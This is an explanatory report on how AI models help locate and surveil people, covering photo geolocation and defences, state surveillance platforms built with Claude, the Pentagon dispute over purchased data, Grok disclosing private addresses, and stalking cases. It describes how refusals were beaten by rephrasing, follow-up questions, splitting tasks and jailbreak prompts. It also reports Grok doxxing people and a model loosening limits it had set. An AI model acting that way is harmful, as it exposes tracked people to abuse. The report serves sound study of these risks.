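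Deleting the location tag from a photo's file is still worthwhile. In 2012, a tag in a published photo revealed where the software entrepreneur John McAfee was hiding. But deleting the tag doesn't remove clues to the location from the picture itself. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues altered the tags on their test photos, o3 named the right city for 27% of them, the same share as with the original tags.

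Developers can train models to refuse. Yang and colleagues had people judge whether a model should reveal the exact location of each of 1,200 photos, only the city or country, or nothing. For a photo of a protest, for example, they judged that a model should reveal nothing. When the researchers asked the models a simple question about location, GPT-5 revealed too much for 47.6% of the photos. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed too much for only 11.5% but too little for 39.2%, including harmless pictures of landmarks.

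Refusals were also easy to overcome. For photos not taken to show a location, OpenAI's o3 gave the exact place for 35% after one question and 97% after a series of follow-up questions. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used prompts written to defeat safeguards and got the models they tested to answer every time. These models date from around 2025, and newer ones may refuse more reliably. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

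### Altering the picture

Adding visible text to a photo saying that geolocation is prohibited can make a model much less likely to give a location. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested this, o3's share of "unknown" answers rose from 33% to 94%, and their agent's rose from 21% to 84%. The notice spoils the picture, though, and an attacker can crop it out or use a model that ignores it.

Other defences alter a photo in ways that people can hardly see but that confuse a model. One earlier method is *GeoShield*, by Liu, Jia and colleagues. Wang and colleagues argue that when a method adjusts individual pixels, weak changes don't protect the photo and strong ones leave visible marks. Their method alters a more abstract representation of the image and then rebuilds the image from it. It cut the share of photos placed within 1 km of their true location to below 5% for commercial models, including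 GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But a photo may stay online for ten years, so a stalker can wait for a model that isn't fooled by the protection the owner chose when posting it.

GeoShift, a method from Shi and colleagues, plants false clues instead of hiding real ones. A model picks another place with a similar climate and landscape, then edits a few details to match it. In the photo of the ship, GeoShift changed "Berkeley" to "Sydney" and the American flag to an Australian one. It made about three edits per photo, for about 6 cents. The share of photos that Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km of their true location fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, and the share within 25 km fell from 58.5% to 12%.

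That is the strongest result here against models that reason step by step, partly because the false clues are visible in the picture and don't depend on a quirk of one model. GeoShift still failed on some photos. In 35% of these failures, a distinctive combination of features was too hard to disguise, and in the other 65% the attacking model detected that the clues conflicted. An attacker who asked for three guesses instead of one got within 1 km for 9% of the protected photos. Conflicts are easier to spot across several photos, since GeoShift could make one picture of a street look like Sydney and the next like Cape Town. Shi and colleagues propose using the same false location for all of them but have not tested this.

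False clues also create a risk that these scores don't measure. A stalker who believes the clues may go to the false location, where somebody else lives.

These alterations only help if someone makes them before the photo goes online. They don't protect pictures that other people have already saved, or people who appear in a stranger's photo. In Yang and colleagues' collection, 31% of the photos had bystanders in the background.

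## How have states and companies used AI to track people?

Researchers who test AI usually give it one person's posts, photos or phone location history. Governments hold far more records than their staff can read. Since at least 2025, police forces and intelligence services have used commercial language models to read some of them.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes surveillance operations that the company found among users of its model Claude and shut down between January and July. Anthropic could see what these users asked for, and it admits that its safeguards failed in several cases, which makes the account more credible. But it chose its most notable cases, so they do not show how common such use is, and it could see little of what happened after the output left its service.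 Anthropic published the report while fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on surveillance, and none of the cases concerns an American agency.

### Mali's Lakana 360

In Mali, a consultant used Claude in place of a team of engineers to build a national surveillance platform called Lakana 360. The consultant probably lives in the capital, Bamako, and was working with the state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks, or about one per inhabitant, although some people own several and many children own none.

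The data came from the mobile networks. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and Anthropic lists several things it does with them:

- It recognises the same voice on different SIM cards.
- It flags people who use encryption or a VPN, a service that hides which sites someone visits.
- It infers secret meetings.
- It keeps watch lists of individuals, tied to particular areas.
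- It matches people against the national biometric register and other state records.

These functions defeat some common precautions. A journalist who buys a new SIM card may be identified from their first call, and encrypting their messages attracts attention. Even someone who never speaks on the phone leaves a record of the masts their phone connects to, which is usually enough to single them out.

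In Mali, an intelligence officer can enter any phone number into a platform and get a dossier written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, but a consultant designed the platform to get around this requirement. The dossier tool's warrant check is off by default, and the platform keeps the data indefinitely.

Anthropic's account is inconsistent about which model writes the dossiers. In one passage, the consultant directed Claude to generate them, while in the overview, Claude built the software and did not analyse the dossiers. The overview is probably right about the finished platform, because that platform runs local models on the service's own computers. This is also why Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account, which ended Claude's work on the design, did not affect the platform already in use. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's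 head of threat intelligence, said that other banned or frustrated users had also moved to open models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*.

Anthropic does not name anyone the platform has harmed, but it cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, which have documented that Malian security services detain and abduct opposition figures, journalists and campaigners. The service therefore already had people it wanted to find and officers who could seize them.

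It is unclear how much Claude added, because Anthropic does not estimate how long human engineers would have needed or what a similar system would have cost. Companies have sold interception equipment to governments for decades, so Mali might have bought something comparable. Still, a state that once needed a foreign supplier, and perhaps export approval from that supplier's government, may now need only one competent programmer.

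### Chinese police and state security

Anthropic attributes several operations to people working for Chinese police or security bodies or their contractors. Its confidence varies, and it has only low confidence that a contractor ran the Syrian operation.

| Likely operator | Data it already had or collected itself | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| A city's cyber police unit | A government surveillance database and social media posts | Queried the database, wrote daily reports on sensitive incidents and tracked a well-known dissident account |
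| Someone at a police academy | Material for a weekly report on unrest | Named 10 private citizens for the police to "control" |
| A local state security bureau | Websites of activist and human rights groups | Wrote daily briefings, profiled activists and looked up the venues of events abroad |
| An office that gathers intelligence on religious groups | News and social media in several languages | Wrote dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures |
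| A contractor interested in Uyghurs in Syria | Messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels | Profiled people, located Uyghur businesses and helped to recruit informants |
| A contractor that monitors public opinion | 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day | Scored them for political sensitivity and wrote briefings on dissidents and minorities |

The police expected the 10 citizens to cause trouble, for example by filing official complaints. "Control" could mean stopping them before they complained, summoning them for coercive questioning, or closely watching their movements and communications. Claude refused the first request, for a weekly report, but produced the list when the user asked in a different way. Anthropic does not know whether the police acted on the list.

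The state security bureau wanted to know where a pro-democracy march in Vancouver would gather, which route it would take and where it would end. It also asked about Uyghur cultural events in Turkey and film screenings organised by the Oslo Freedom Forum. It didn't need phone data for this, because organisers have to publish a march's route so that people can join. Anyone who reads the route knows where many of the city's Chinese dissidents will be that afternoon. The bureau later turned its working method into a manual for using AI.

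The Syrian case came closest to direct contact with the targets. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote messages in the Syrian dialect, translated the replies and played an "expert" who checked whether the deception was convincing. The operator offered people money to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army and looked for candidates who were poor, disillusioned or separated from their families. The operator also noted who still had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, which someone could use as a threat only if they could reach those relatives. Claude refused several requests, including help with covert interrogation. Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed to inform.

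The religious affairs office is Anthropic's main evidence that AI is replacing staff. According to Anthropic's overview, a single office now does work that once took many teams of analysts, and produces thousands of investigations a month. The detailed case study describes one operator running four lines of work, but it gives no earlier staff numbers and does not explain how Anthropic knows about them. The output is probably real, since Anthropic could count the documents, but the claim that AI is replacing staff needs better support.

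### Iranian units, a commercial vendor and stolen hotel records

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units, which it links with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. One unit had offices across Iran's provinces and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in Qom, used Claude to write surveillance software. Its main product was a Firefox browser extension that looked like a prayer-time finder but collected people's identities from social networks. It also built a tool that matched phone numbers to names.

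Both units sent their findings to a national system called Arman, where a person's file includes their identity number, beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts and a tab marked "action". Anthropic does not report what action followed.

Claude refused requests for explicit profiling but often helped to write the software. In another Iranian case, it refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but refused less consistently when the user split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. This kind of misuse is hard to prevent because a form that displays a name, identity number and address needs much the same code whether it is for a clinic or the secret police.

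A third Iranian account worked on a domestic surveillance system that combined licence-plate recognition with equipment that intercepts phones' identifiers. Such a system could link a car to the phones travelling in it, so it could record both a driver who left their phone at home and a passenger who has no car. A fourth account used Claude to gather public information about hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora who were already on a list of targets.

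The commercial vendor was S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, or someone acting for it. The operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each user's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. The users were in Iran and the Gulf or belonged to the diaspora, and the reports were in formal Arabic, which suggests customers in Gulf governments. Anthropic banned the operator's account in June 2026, while the project was still a pilot, and found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people.

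In all these cases AI mostly processed data that the operator already had or could easily collect. A Russian espionage group also used AI to help steal the data. It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then combined the hotels' guest records with data from the guests' devices to pick out people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers. Hotel records may be more useful to an attacker than the address of a home the person has left, because they show where the person is staying.

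### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI's February 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a surveillance tool. The tool was meant to search Western social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and pass them to the Chinese authorities. It seems to have run on a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama, so closing the ChatGPT accounts would not have stopped it.

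According to OpenAI's October 2025 report, a user with suspected links to a Chinese government body asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a tracking system. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the police when Uyghurs or other people they considered risky were about to travel. ChatGPT worked on the proposal, not on real bookings, and the case does not show that anyone built the system.

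### Lavender and Where's Daddy?

The gravest allegations about AI and location data concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on two Israeli military systems in +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously.

The officers said that a program called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known militants and looked for similar features in other people, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. Early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army allowed officers to use its lists widely after they checked a sample and found it right about 90% of the time. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people by mistake. One officer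 said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man.

A second system, Where's Daddy?, tracked the marked men and sent an alert when one entered his family's home. The air force could then bomb the house. According to the officers, the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. They also described mistakes that can happen with any phone-tracking system, such as when a militant has given his phone to a relative or leaves the house between the alert and the strike.

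The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts must check each target independently against the army's rules and international law.

The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with later evidence. A week after Abraham's article, the Guardian reported on a recorded 2023 talk by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described using machine learning to find new militants from a list of known ones, and said that people, not the software, made the decisions. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after finding evidence for parts of the Guardian's reporting that the army was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in bulk. Israel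 therefore had the method and the kind of data that the officers described. The figures of 37,000 names, 20 seconds and 10% errors still depend on the officers' accounts.

### The Pentagon and purchased data on Americans

American agencies buy location data through products such as Webloc. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out partly over whether Claude could analyse such data. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic's terms did not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

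Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, describes how the relationship between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording, and the company refused. In March, he declared that using Claude was a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

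Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but objects that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. He says some of this is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

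The Pentagon replied that the law and its own policies already forbid mass surveillance of Americans, so the contract did not need to. Emil Michael, its technology chief, called the idea that it wanted to spy on Americans "crazy", according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). Scott's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the government wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations. The Pentagon's denial and this report can both be true if buying data does not count as surveillance. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* says that the Pentagon holds this view, and that the dispute therefore depends on what "mass domestic surveillance" means.

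The Pentagon also argued more broadly that a supplier should not be able to restrict lawful military operations. Lawfare reports that the government feared undisclosed limits inside the product could endanger troops. This concern is serious for a model that might refuse a request during a battle, but much weaker for analysing purchased data at home, where a refusal would at worst delay an analyst. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, neither restriction had held back the military's use of Claude.

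Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was more about personalities and politics than policy (*AI's mass surveillance problem*). But The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown* reports that the two sides still disagreed over bulk data on Americans on the last day of talks, even though the Pentagon was by then ready to drop vague phrases such as "as appropriate" from its promises. Anthropic's position was also narrower than its slogan implied. Scott cites a New Yorker story suggesting that the company would have let Claude analyse communications collected under a foreign intelligence law, which include messages to and from Americans.

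OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. After heavy criticism, it added a clause on 2 March that, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use the company's services.

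This clause looks close to what Anthropic had asked for, but the digital rights group EFF objects to the word "deliberate", because agencies often collect Americans' data incidentally or buy it. According to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the agreement does not permit the analysis of bulk data bought from brokers. The clause is a real limit if the Pentagon reads it as Barak does, but it prevents little if the Pentagon holds that loading a million phones' movements into a model does not deliberately track any of their owners.

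In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to use AI on its classified networks. The stated purpose was "lawful operational use", which resembles the wording Anthropic had refused. Senator Ron Wyden had already asked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI which surveillance uses their government contracts prohibit, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Major AI Companies About Federal Contracts After Pentagon Bans Anthropic*. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a lawsuit, but many are heavily redacted.

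Courts have split on Hegseth's use of two laws to punish Anthropic. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down his decision under one law as unlawful retaliation and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld his decision under the other law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

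Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was already preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October. A final ruling could settle whether the government could exclude Anthropic but still leave open whether the military may use another company's AI to analyse Americans' purchased location records.

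### Does AI change what agencies could already do?

Agencies were buying such data long before they had language models to analyze it. In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee that the bureau buys commercially available information and has gained valuable intelligence from it, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data*. Wyden took this as an admission that the FBI buys location data. Patel did not say so explicitly, but his predecessor had acknowledged in 2023 that the bureau once bought location data derived from internet advertising. The committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, defended the practice, arguing that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to use it to find a child molester or a cartel leader.

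Older software, such as Webloc, could already do a lot with these records, and analysts have long used Palantir's Gotham platform to combine many kinds of data. In January 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, a report for the US intelligence director warned that purchased data could identify everyone at a protest. Finding coordinates inside a boundary is a simple database search, so the objection is right that a language model adds almost nothing to that step.

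Scott replies that AI frees agencies from the limits of human capacity. Just Security adds that a language model, unlike older tools, can work from unsorted messages and reports. An analyst can also ask it who in the data seems to hold a given opinion, or who is likely to join a protest against immigration raids.

By a rough calculation, AI agents could save an agency years of work in identifying the people at a single protest. Suppose it has the trails of 10,000 phones that were there and wants their owners' names. If an analyst needed two hours for each phone, an invented figure, the job would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's work. At the $2.24 per trail that Thees and colleagues paid for their AI agents, it would cost $22,400. If their Swiss results held, the agents would name about 4,200 people correctly and 230 wrongly. An agency could always have hired ten analysts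 for a year, but it would have needed a much stronger reason to do that than to spend $22,400.

Klein told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target. The Chinese and Iranian cases mostly support him, since the targets were the dissidents, minorities and exiles whom these governments have pursued for decades. But cost also affects whether a government tracks less prominent people. The religious affairs office's targets ranged from cardinals to private citizens, and the 10 people named for "control" were not public figures. Anthropic has no comparable figures from before AI, so these cases are only weak evidence that surveillance is reaching less prominent people.

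Approval rules, rather than a shortage of labour, have sometimes limited tracking. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it kept the locations of phones in the United States in a separate database, and that staff needed approval from its lawyers, its oversight office and its senior leaders to search it. It had granted permission five times in two and a half years. Faster analysis, by people or AI, would not have changed that number. However, the agency made the rule itself and could relax it, since Congress has not passed any of the bills that would restrict purchases of such data.

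Automated analysis also produces more names to check. Just Security warns that analysts tend to trust a computer's answer, and that they may fear blame for ignoring a warning more than for acting on a false one. In the protest example, the agents would produce about 4,400 names. An analyst who spent 20 seconds on each, as the Israeli officer said he did, would finish in about 25 hours. Spending an hour on each would take more than two years of full-time work. An agency therefore still needs a lot of staff time to check its results properly. If it skips the checks, it will put many of the 230 wrongly named people on its list.

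## Will a chatbot help someone find another person?

A lone user doesn't have the phone records and police databases that governments have fed into AI, but often needs only one address. A consumer chatbot with web search can look for it in seconds, and whether the user gets it depends largely on the company that runs the chatbot.

### Grok and the 33 names

In December 2025, reporters at the news site Futurism tested whether Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would give out private people's addresses. They entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures into the free web version, with hardly any further prompting. Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reports the results. (To dox someone is to publish private details about them, such as an address.)

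| What Grok returned | Names |
|---|---|
| The person's current home address | 10 |
| A former home address | 7 |
| A correct work address | 4 |
| Details of other people, often with similar names | about 12 |
| A flat refusal | 1 |

The counts add up to 34, probably because the "dozen" answers about other people was a round figure.

Grok often added details nobody had asked for, including phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives. The relatives' addresses may be the most useful of these to a violent man whose wife has left him, because she may be staying with family.

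Ten out of 33 is 30%, but with so few names the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%. The reporters also presumably chose people whose addresses they could check, so the names were not a random sample. Wrong answers are dangerous too. About two-thirds of the roughly 29 answers that gave a home address for the target or someone else's details would have sent a visitor to a former home or to a stranger. A stalker who knows the victim's age or city could rule out many of these, and Grok prompted for more details to narrow its lists.

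xAI did not reply to Futurism. Its terms of service forbid "violating a person's privacy", and its model card, a document that describes a model and its safeguards, promises filters against some kinds of harmful request. The card did not list stalking or requests for personal information among them. The test is now a year old and xAI may have changed Grok since. Anyone could check by running the same 33 names again.

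Grok also answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X. A few days before the test, it appeared to post the home address of media personality Dave Portnoy, Wilkins reports in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*. Anyone reading the thread can see Grok's answer, so one person's question can expose an address to thousands of others. In a follow-up the same week, Dupré found that Grok would also give detailed advice on stalking.

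The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents. Its entry *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) reasonably classes the disclosures as harm that has already happened, because giving out the information is itself a breach of privacy. But this does not mean that anyone used one of these addresses to find a victim. *Incident 1443* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, comes closer to showing that kind of misuse. Grok reportedly gave an adult performer's legal name and birthdate without anyone asking for them. She said she had worked to keep them private, and that accounts impersonating her under her legal name then appeared. If her account is right, Grok connected a stage name to a real person, which is often the hardest step for a stranger trying to find someone.

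### What Grok added to a web search

Grok got these addresses from existing sources. In *Dear Chatbots*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Sherman (2026) points out that Futurism's screenshots show a data broker credited as the source of at least some of them. Anyone could have found the same broker with a search engine.

Dupré accepts that the information was already online but argues that brokers' websites are cluttered and hard to use, while Grok compared their records with social media profiles, workplace pages and school records. This is plausible, but Futurism did not time a person looking up the same 33 names with a search engine, so its test shows what Grok disclosed, not how much easier it made the search. For someone who already has a full name, Grok probably saves a few minutes and a small fee.

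Saving effort could matter more to someone acting on impulse. A man who is drunk and angry may not compare six broker listings or enter his card details, but he may well type a name into a chatbot already open on his phone. Nobody has measured how many stalkers act on impulse in this way.

### How the other chatbots answered

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests from Futurism, citing privacy. They clearly behaved differently from Grok, but Dupré does not say how many names the reporters tried on each of the three, so this comparison is less exact than the Grok test.

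In January 2026, Sherman asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI for someone's home address. All four refused. But he did not name anybody, so the chatbots had no one to look up, and their refusals are weak evidence of how they would respond to a real name.

Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find a home address. Both described several kinds of source and warned against harassment. Gemini also named particular people-search brokers without being asked. ChatGPT at first mentioned such brokers only as a category, but named ten when he asked for them. He did not ask Claude or Meta AI these later questions.

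Sherman thinks Gemini's answer was worse because it saved the user a step. The step is small, as his experiment shows, and he acknowledges that users could learn the same thing from a search engine or a social media post. A list of brokers also helps people who want their own records removed. The more serious problem is that both chatbots answered a question whose only stated purpose was to get around their refusal. Sherman calls for testing more models, including those from Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, and for testing whether users can get past the refusals he got.

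### Why the request is hard to judge

A stalker's request for someone's address can be word for word the same as a legitimate one. Process servers need to know where people live so they can deliver court papers. A journalist may want to give someone a chance to respond to an accusation, and a woman may be looking for the brother she lost touch with after their parents' divorce. Even a stalking victim may need her stalker's address so that a court can notify him of a protection order.

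The chatbot can ask why a user wants to find someone, as ChatGPT did with Sherman, but it cannot check the answer. A man whose wife has fled with their children can truthfully say he is a father looking for his family and leave out that they fled.

A company has to weigh the harm that refusals prevent against the time they take from innocent users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 requests for a person's address comes from someone who means harm, and that a refusal makes one in 20 of these people give up. The company must then refuse 2,000 requests, 1,980 of them innocent, to stop one person who means harm. If each innocent user loses ten minutes finding the address another way, they lose 330 hours in total. Most people would probably accept that to stop one stalker from reaching his victim.

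The answer changes if some innocent users, such as a daughter trying to reach her father before he dies, lose much more than ten minutes, or if hardly any stalkers give up. The usual objection to refusals is that anyone can get the address from a broker. If the broker is easy to use, a refusal does little to stop a stalker, but it also barely inconveniences an honest user.

A model often has more context than the request itself. A user may have spent weeks describing an ex-girlfriend who no longer answers his calls before he asks where she lives. His question would be ambiguous on its own, but the earlier messages make it clear that he is trying to find someone who has stopped responding to him.

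### Company rules and refusal tests

The companies' rules differ in how directly they deal with tracking people. xAI's terms of service ban violating privacy, which is broad enough to cover a stalker's request, but Grok's answers show that such a rule doesn't by itself make a model refuse. Anthropic tests tracking and surveillance as a separate area when it checks whether its models follow its usage policy. If OpenAI's systems detect that a user may be planning to hurt another person, a team can review the conversations and, in serious cases, tell the police.

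Anthropic's tests give some idea of how often a model refuses. Anthropic (2026) let its models control a computer in a closed test environment and gave them 112 harmful tasks in three areas: spying on people or gathering their data without consent, producing and distributing harmful material, and large-scale abuse.

| Model | Tasks refused | Tasks not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (older) | 58.9% | about 46 |
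| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.5% | about 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.5% | about 23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.6% | about 19 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 87.5% | 14 |

The small Haiku model improved a lot between versions. But the score combines all three areas, so it doesn't show how the models did on surveillance tasks alone. If each area had about 37 tasks, the 23 that Opus 5.5 did not refuse could include none of the surveillance tasks or well over half of them.

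In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that reports the model's tests, Anthropic describes having another AI model play a user who gradually steers a conversation towards harm. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, with more safeguards around it. Without the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model in its Claude app, Mythos 5.1 did worse on tracking and surveillance than its predecessor, Mythos 5, though Anthropic does not say in its discussion how much worse. Across the areas tested, Anthropic's reviewers noticed two habits that would help a patient stalker: the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

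The same card reports how the model responded to single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 avoided helping with 94.67% of them on its own and 99.53% with the app's instructions, so about one request in 19 got some help without the instructions and about one in 210 with them. These figures don't measure how often the model helps with stalking, since questions about illegal drugs explain most of its shortfall against Claude Opus 5. They do show how much the instructions matter, and other companies that build products on the model have to write their own.

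The model refused none of the harmless requests when used on its own and 0.34% of them in the app. These requests also covered all 16 areas, and few may have resembled those of the journalist or the process server, so the low refusal rates may not apply to them.

Progress over time is also hard to follow. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic substantially rewrote its test conversations about tracking and surveillance to keep up with new methods of abuse, and it warns that scores may differ from those in earlier cards. The rewrite was sensible, since an outdated test makes a model look safer than it is. In one of the new conversations, Sonnet 5 designed a set of categories for profiling people but declined to sort real social media posts into them.

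These results are for models without the monitoring that Anthropic adds in its products, so users may get less help than the figures suggest. None of the tests measures how often a model gives out the correct address of a named private person, which is what Futurism measured. A company could measure this with a few hundred consenting volunteers.

### Chatbots in criminal cases

Futurism's reporters meant no harm to the people they looked up. In court cases from 2025 and 2026, offenders who used chatbots rarely used them to find an address.

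Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old in Florida, began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about the end of a six-month relationship. He described his ex-girlfriend's interests and the places she often went, and within weeks he was threatening to rape and kill her. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage. In May, federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. By then he was also threatening her family. A deputy who read the messages thought he was rehearsing and planning rather than venting.

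The police arrested Zhou that month. He had also been pestering the woman directly from phone numbers generated by apps, and she had saved many of the messages. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written death threats and unlawful use of a phone. The charges carried up to 25 years in prison, but under the plea agreement he got eight years' probation and no felony conviction on his record.

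Zhou did not need a chatbot or a search engine to find his ex-girlfriend, because he already knew where she went. The records the police received contained only his side of the conversation, so they do not show whether ChatGPT encouraged him, discouraged him or helped him plan. They do show that OpenAI's monitoring brought a dangerous man to the attention of the police. 凤凰网 notes that such reports from the company are still rare.

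In another case, ChatGPT may have made a stalker more confident. Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the ‘Haters,’ Indictment Says* describes a Pittsburgh man who harassed 11 women across more than five states. He allegedly said the chatbot had told him to keep messaging women and to go where the "wife type" gathers, such as athletic communities. One victim worked at a Pilates studio. She got several emergency protective orders, which he violated, and she had to move out of her home. The AI Incident Database records that he pleaded guilty in March 2026 to cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats.

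A search engine could have given him a list of gyms but not praise for going to them. The evidence for the praise is his own account of what ChatGPT wrote, and stalkers have reasons to claim that someone approved of them. Even if his account is accurate, the advice was about where to meet women in general and did not give the location of any of the 11.

AI has contributed more clearly to exposing and humiliating victims than to finding them. In a lawsuit from April 2026, a woman alleges that her ex-boyfriend used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports portraying her as disturbed and dangerous, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). He already knew these people. The model allegedly let him produce many long, official-looking documents faster than he could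 have written them himself, which a search engine could not have done.

Other stalking cases involve fake sexual images made with AI. The US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* (2026) reports that an Ohio man admitted making such images. In the department's *New York man faces federal cyberstalking charge after posting AI-generated nude images* (2026), prosecutors allege that a 21-year-old spread them through accounts that appeared to belong to his victim. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* describes an earlier case, from 2024, in which a man allegedly posted a woman's home address and phone number on a forum along with fake nude pictures, and programmed her personal information into two public chatbot sites. He already had the information, and the chatbots gave him another way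 to pass it to strangers.

Two further cases involve violence but not a search for a particular person. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026) reports that, according to state authorities, ChatGPT told the man who attacked Florida State University in 2025 when and where he would find the most people. This was a prediction about a crowd, and he could have made much the same one by watching the campus for a day. WUSF's *What to know about how the suspect in the killing* (2026) reports that a former American football player asked ChatGPT whether certain injuries could look like the result of a fall, hours before police found his girlfriend dead in their home. He lived with her, so he did not need help finding her.

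None of these offenders is known to have got a victim's address from a chatbot. This fits the stalking surveys, in which most victims know their stalker. But it is weak evidence that chatbots never supply addresses, because prosecutors learn about a conversation only if someone reports it or the police recover it. Prosecutors who already have a confession and many threatening messages also have little reason to find out where the address came from.

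### Searching by face

A chatbot needs a name to look up an address. Someone who has only seen a woman on a train may have a photo of her but not her name. Face-search services compare a photo with pictures from across the web and return pages that seem to show the same person. If one of those pages is a company's staff list, it gives her name and employer.

This makes face search potentially more dangerous than a chatbot in the hands of a stranger. An ordinary text search is a fair substitute for asking Grok about a name, but it can't search for a face.

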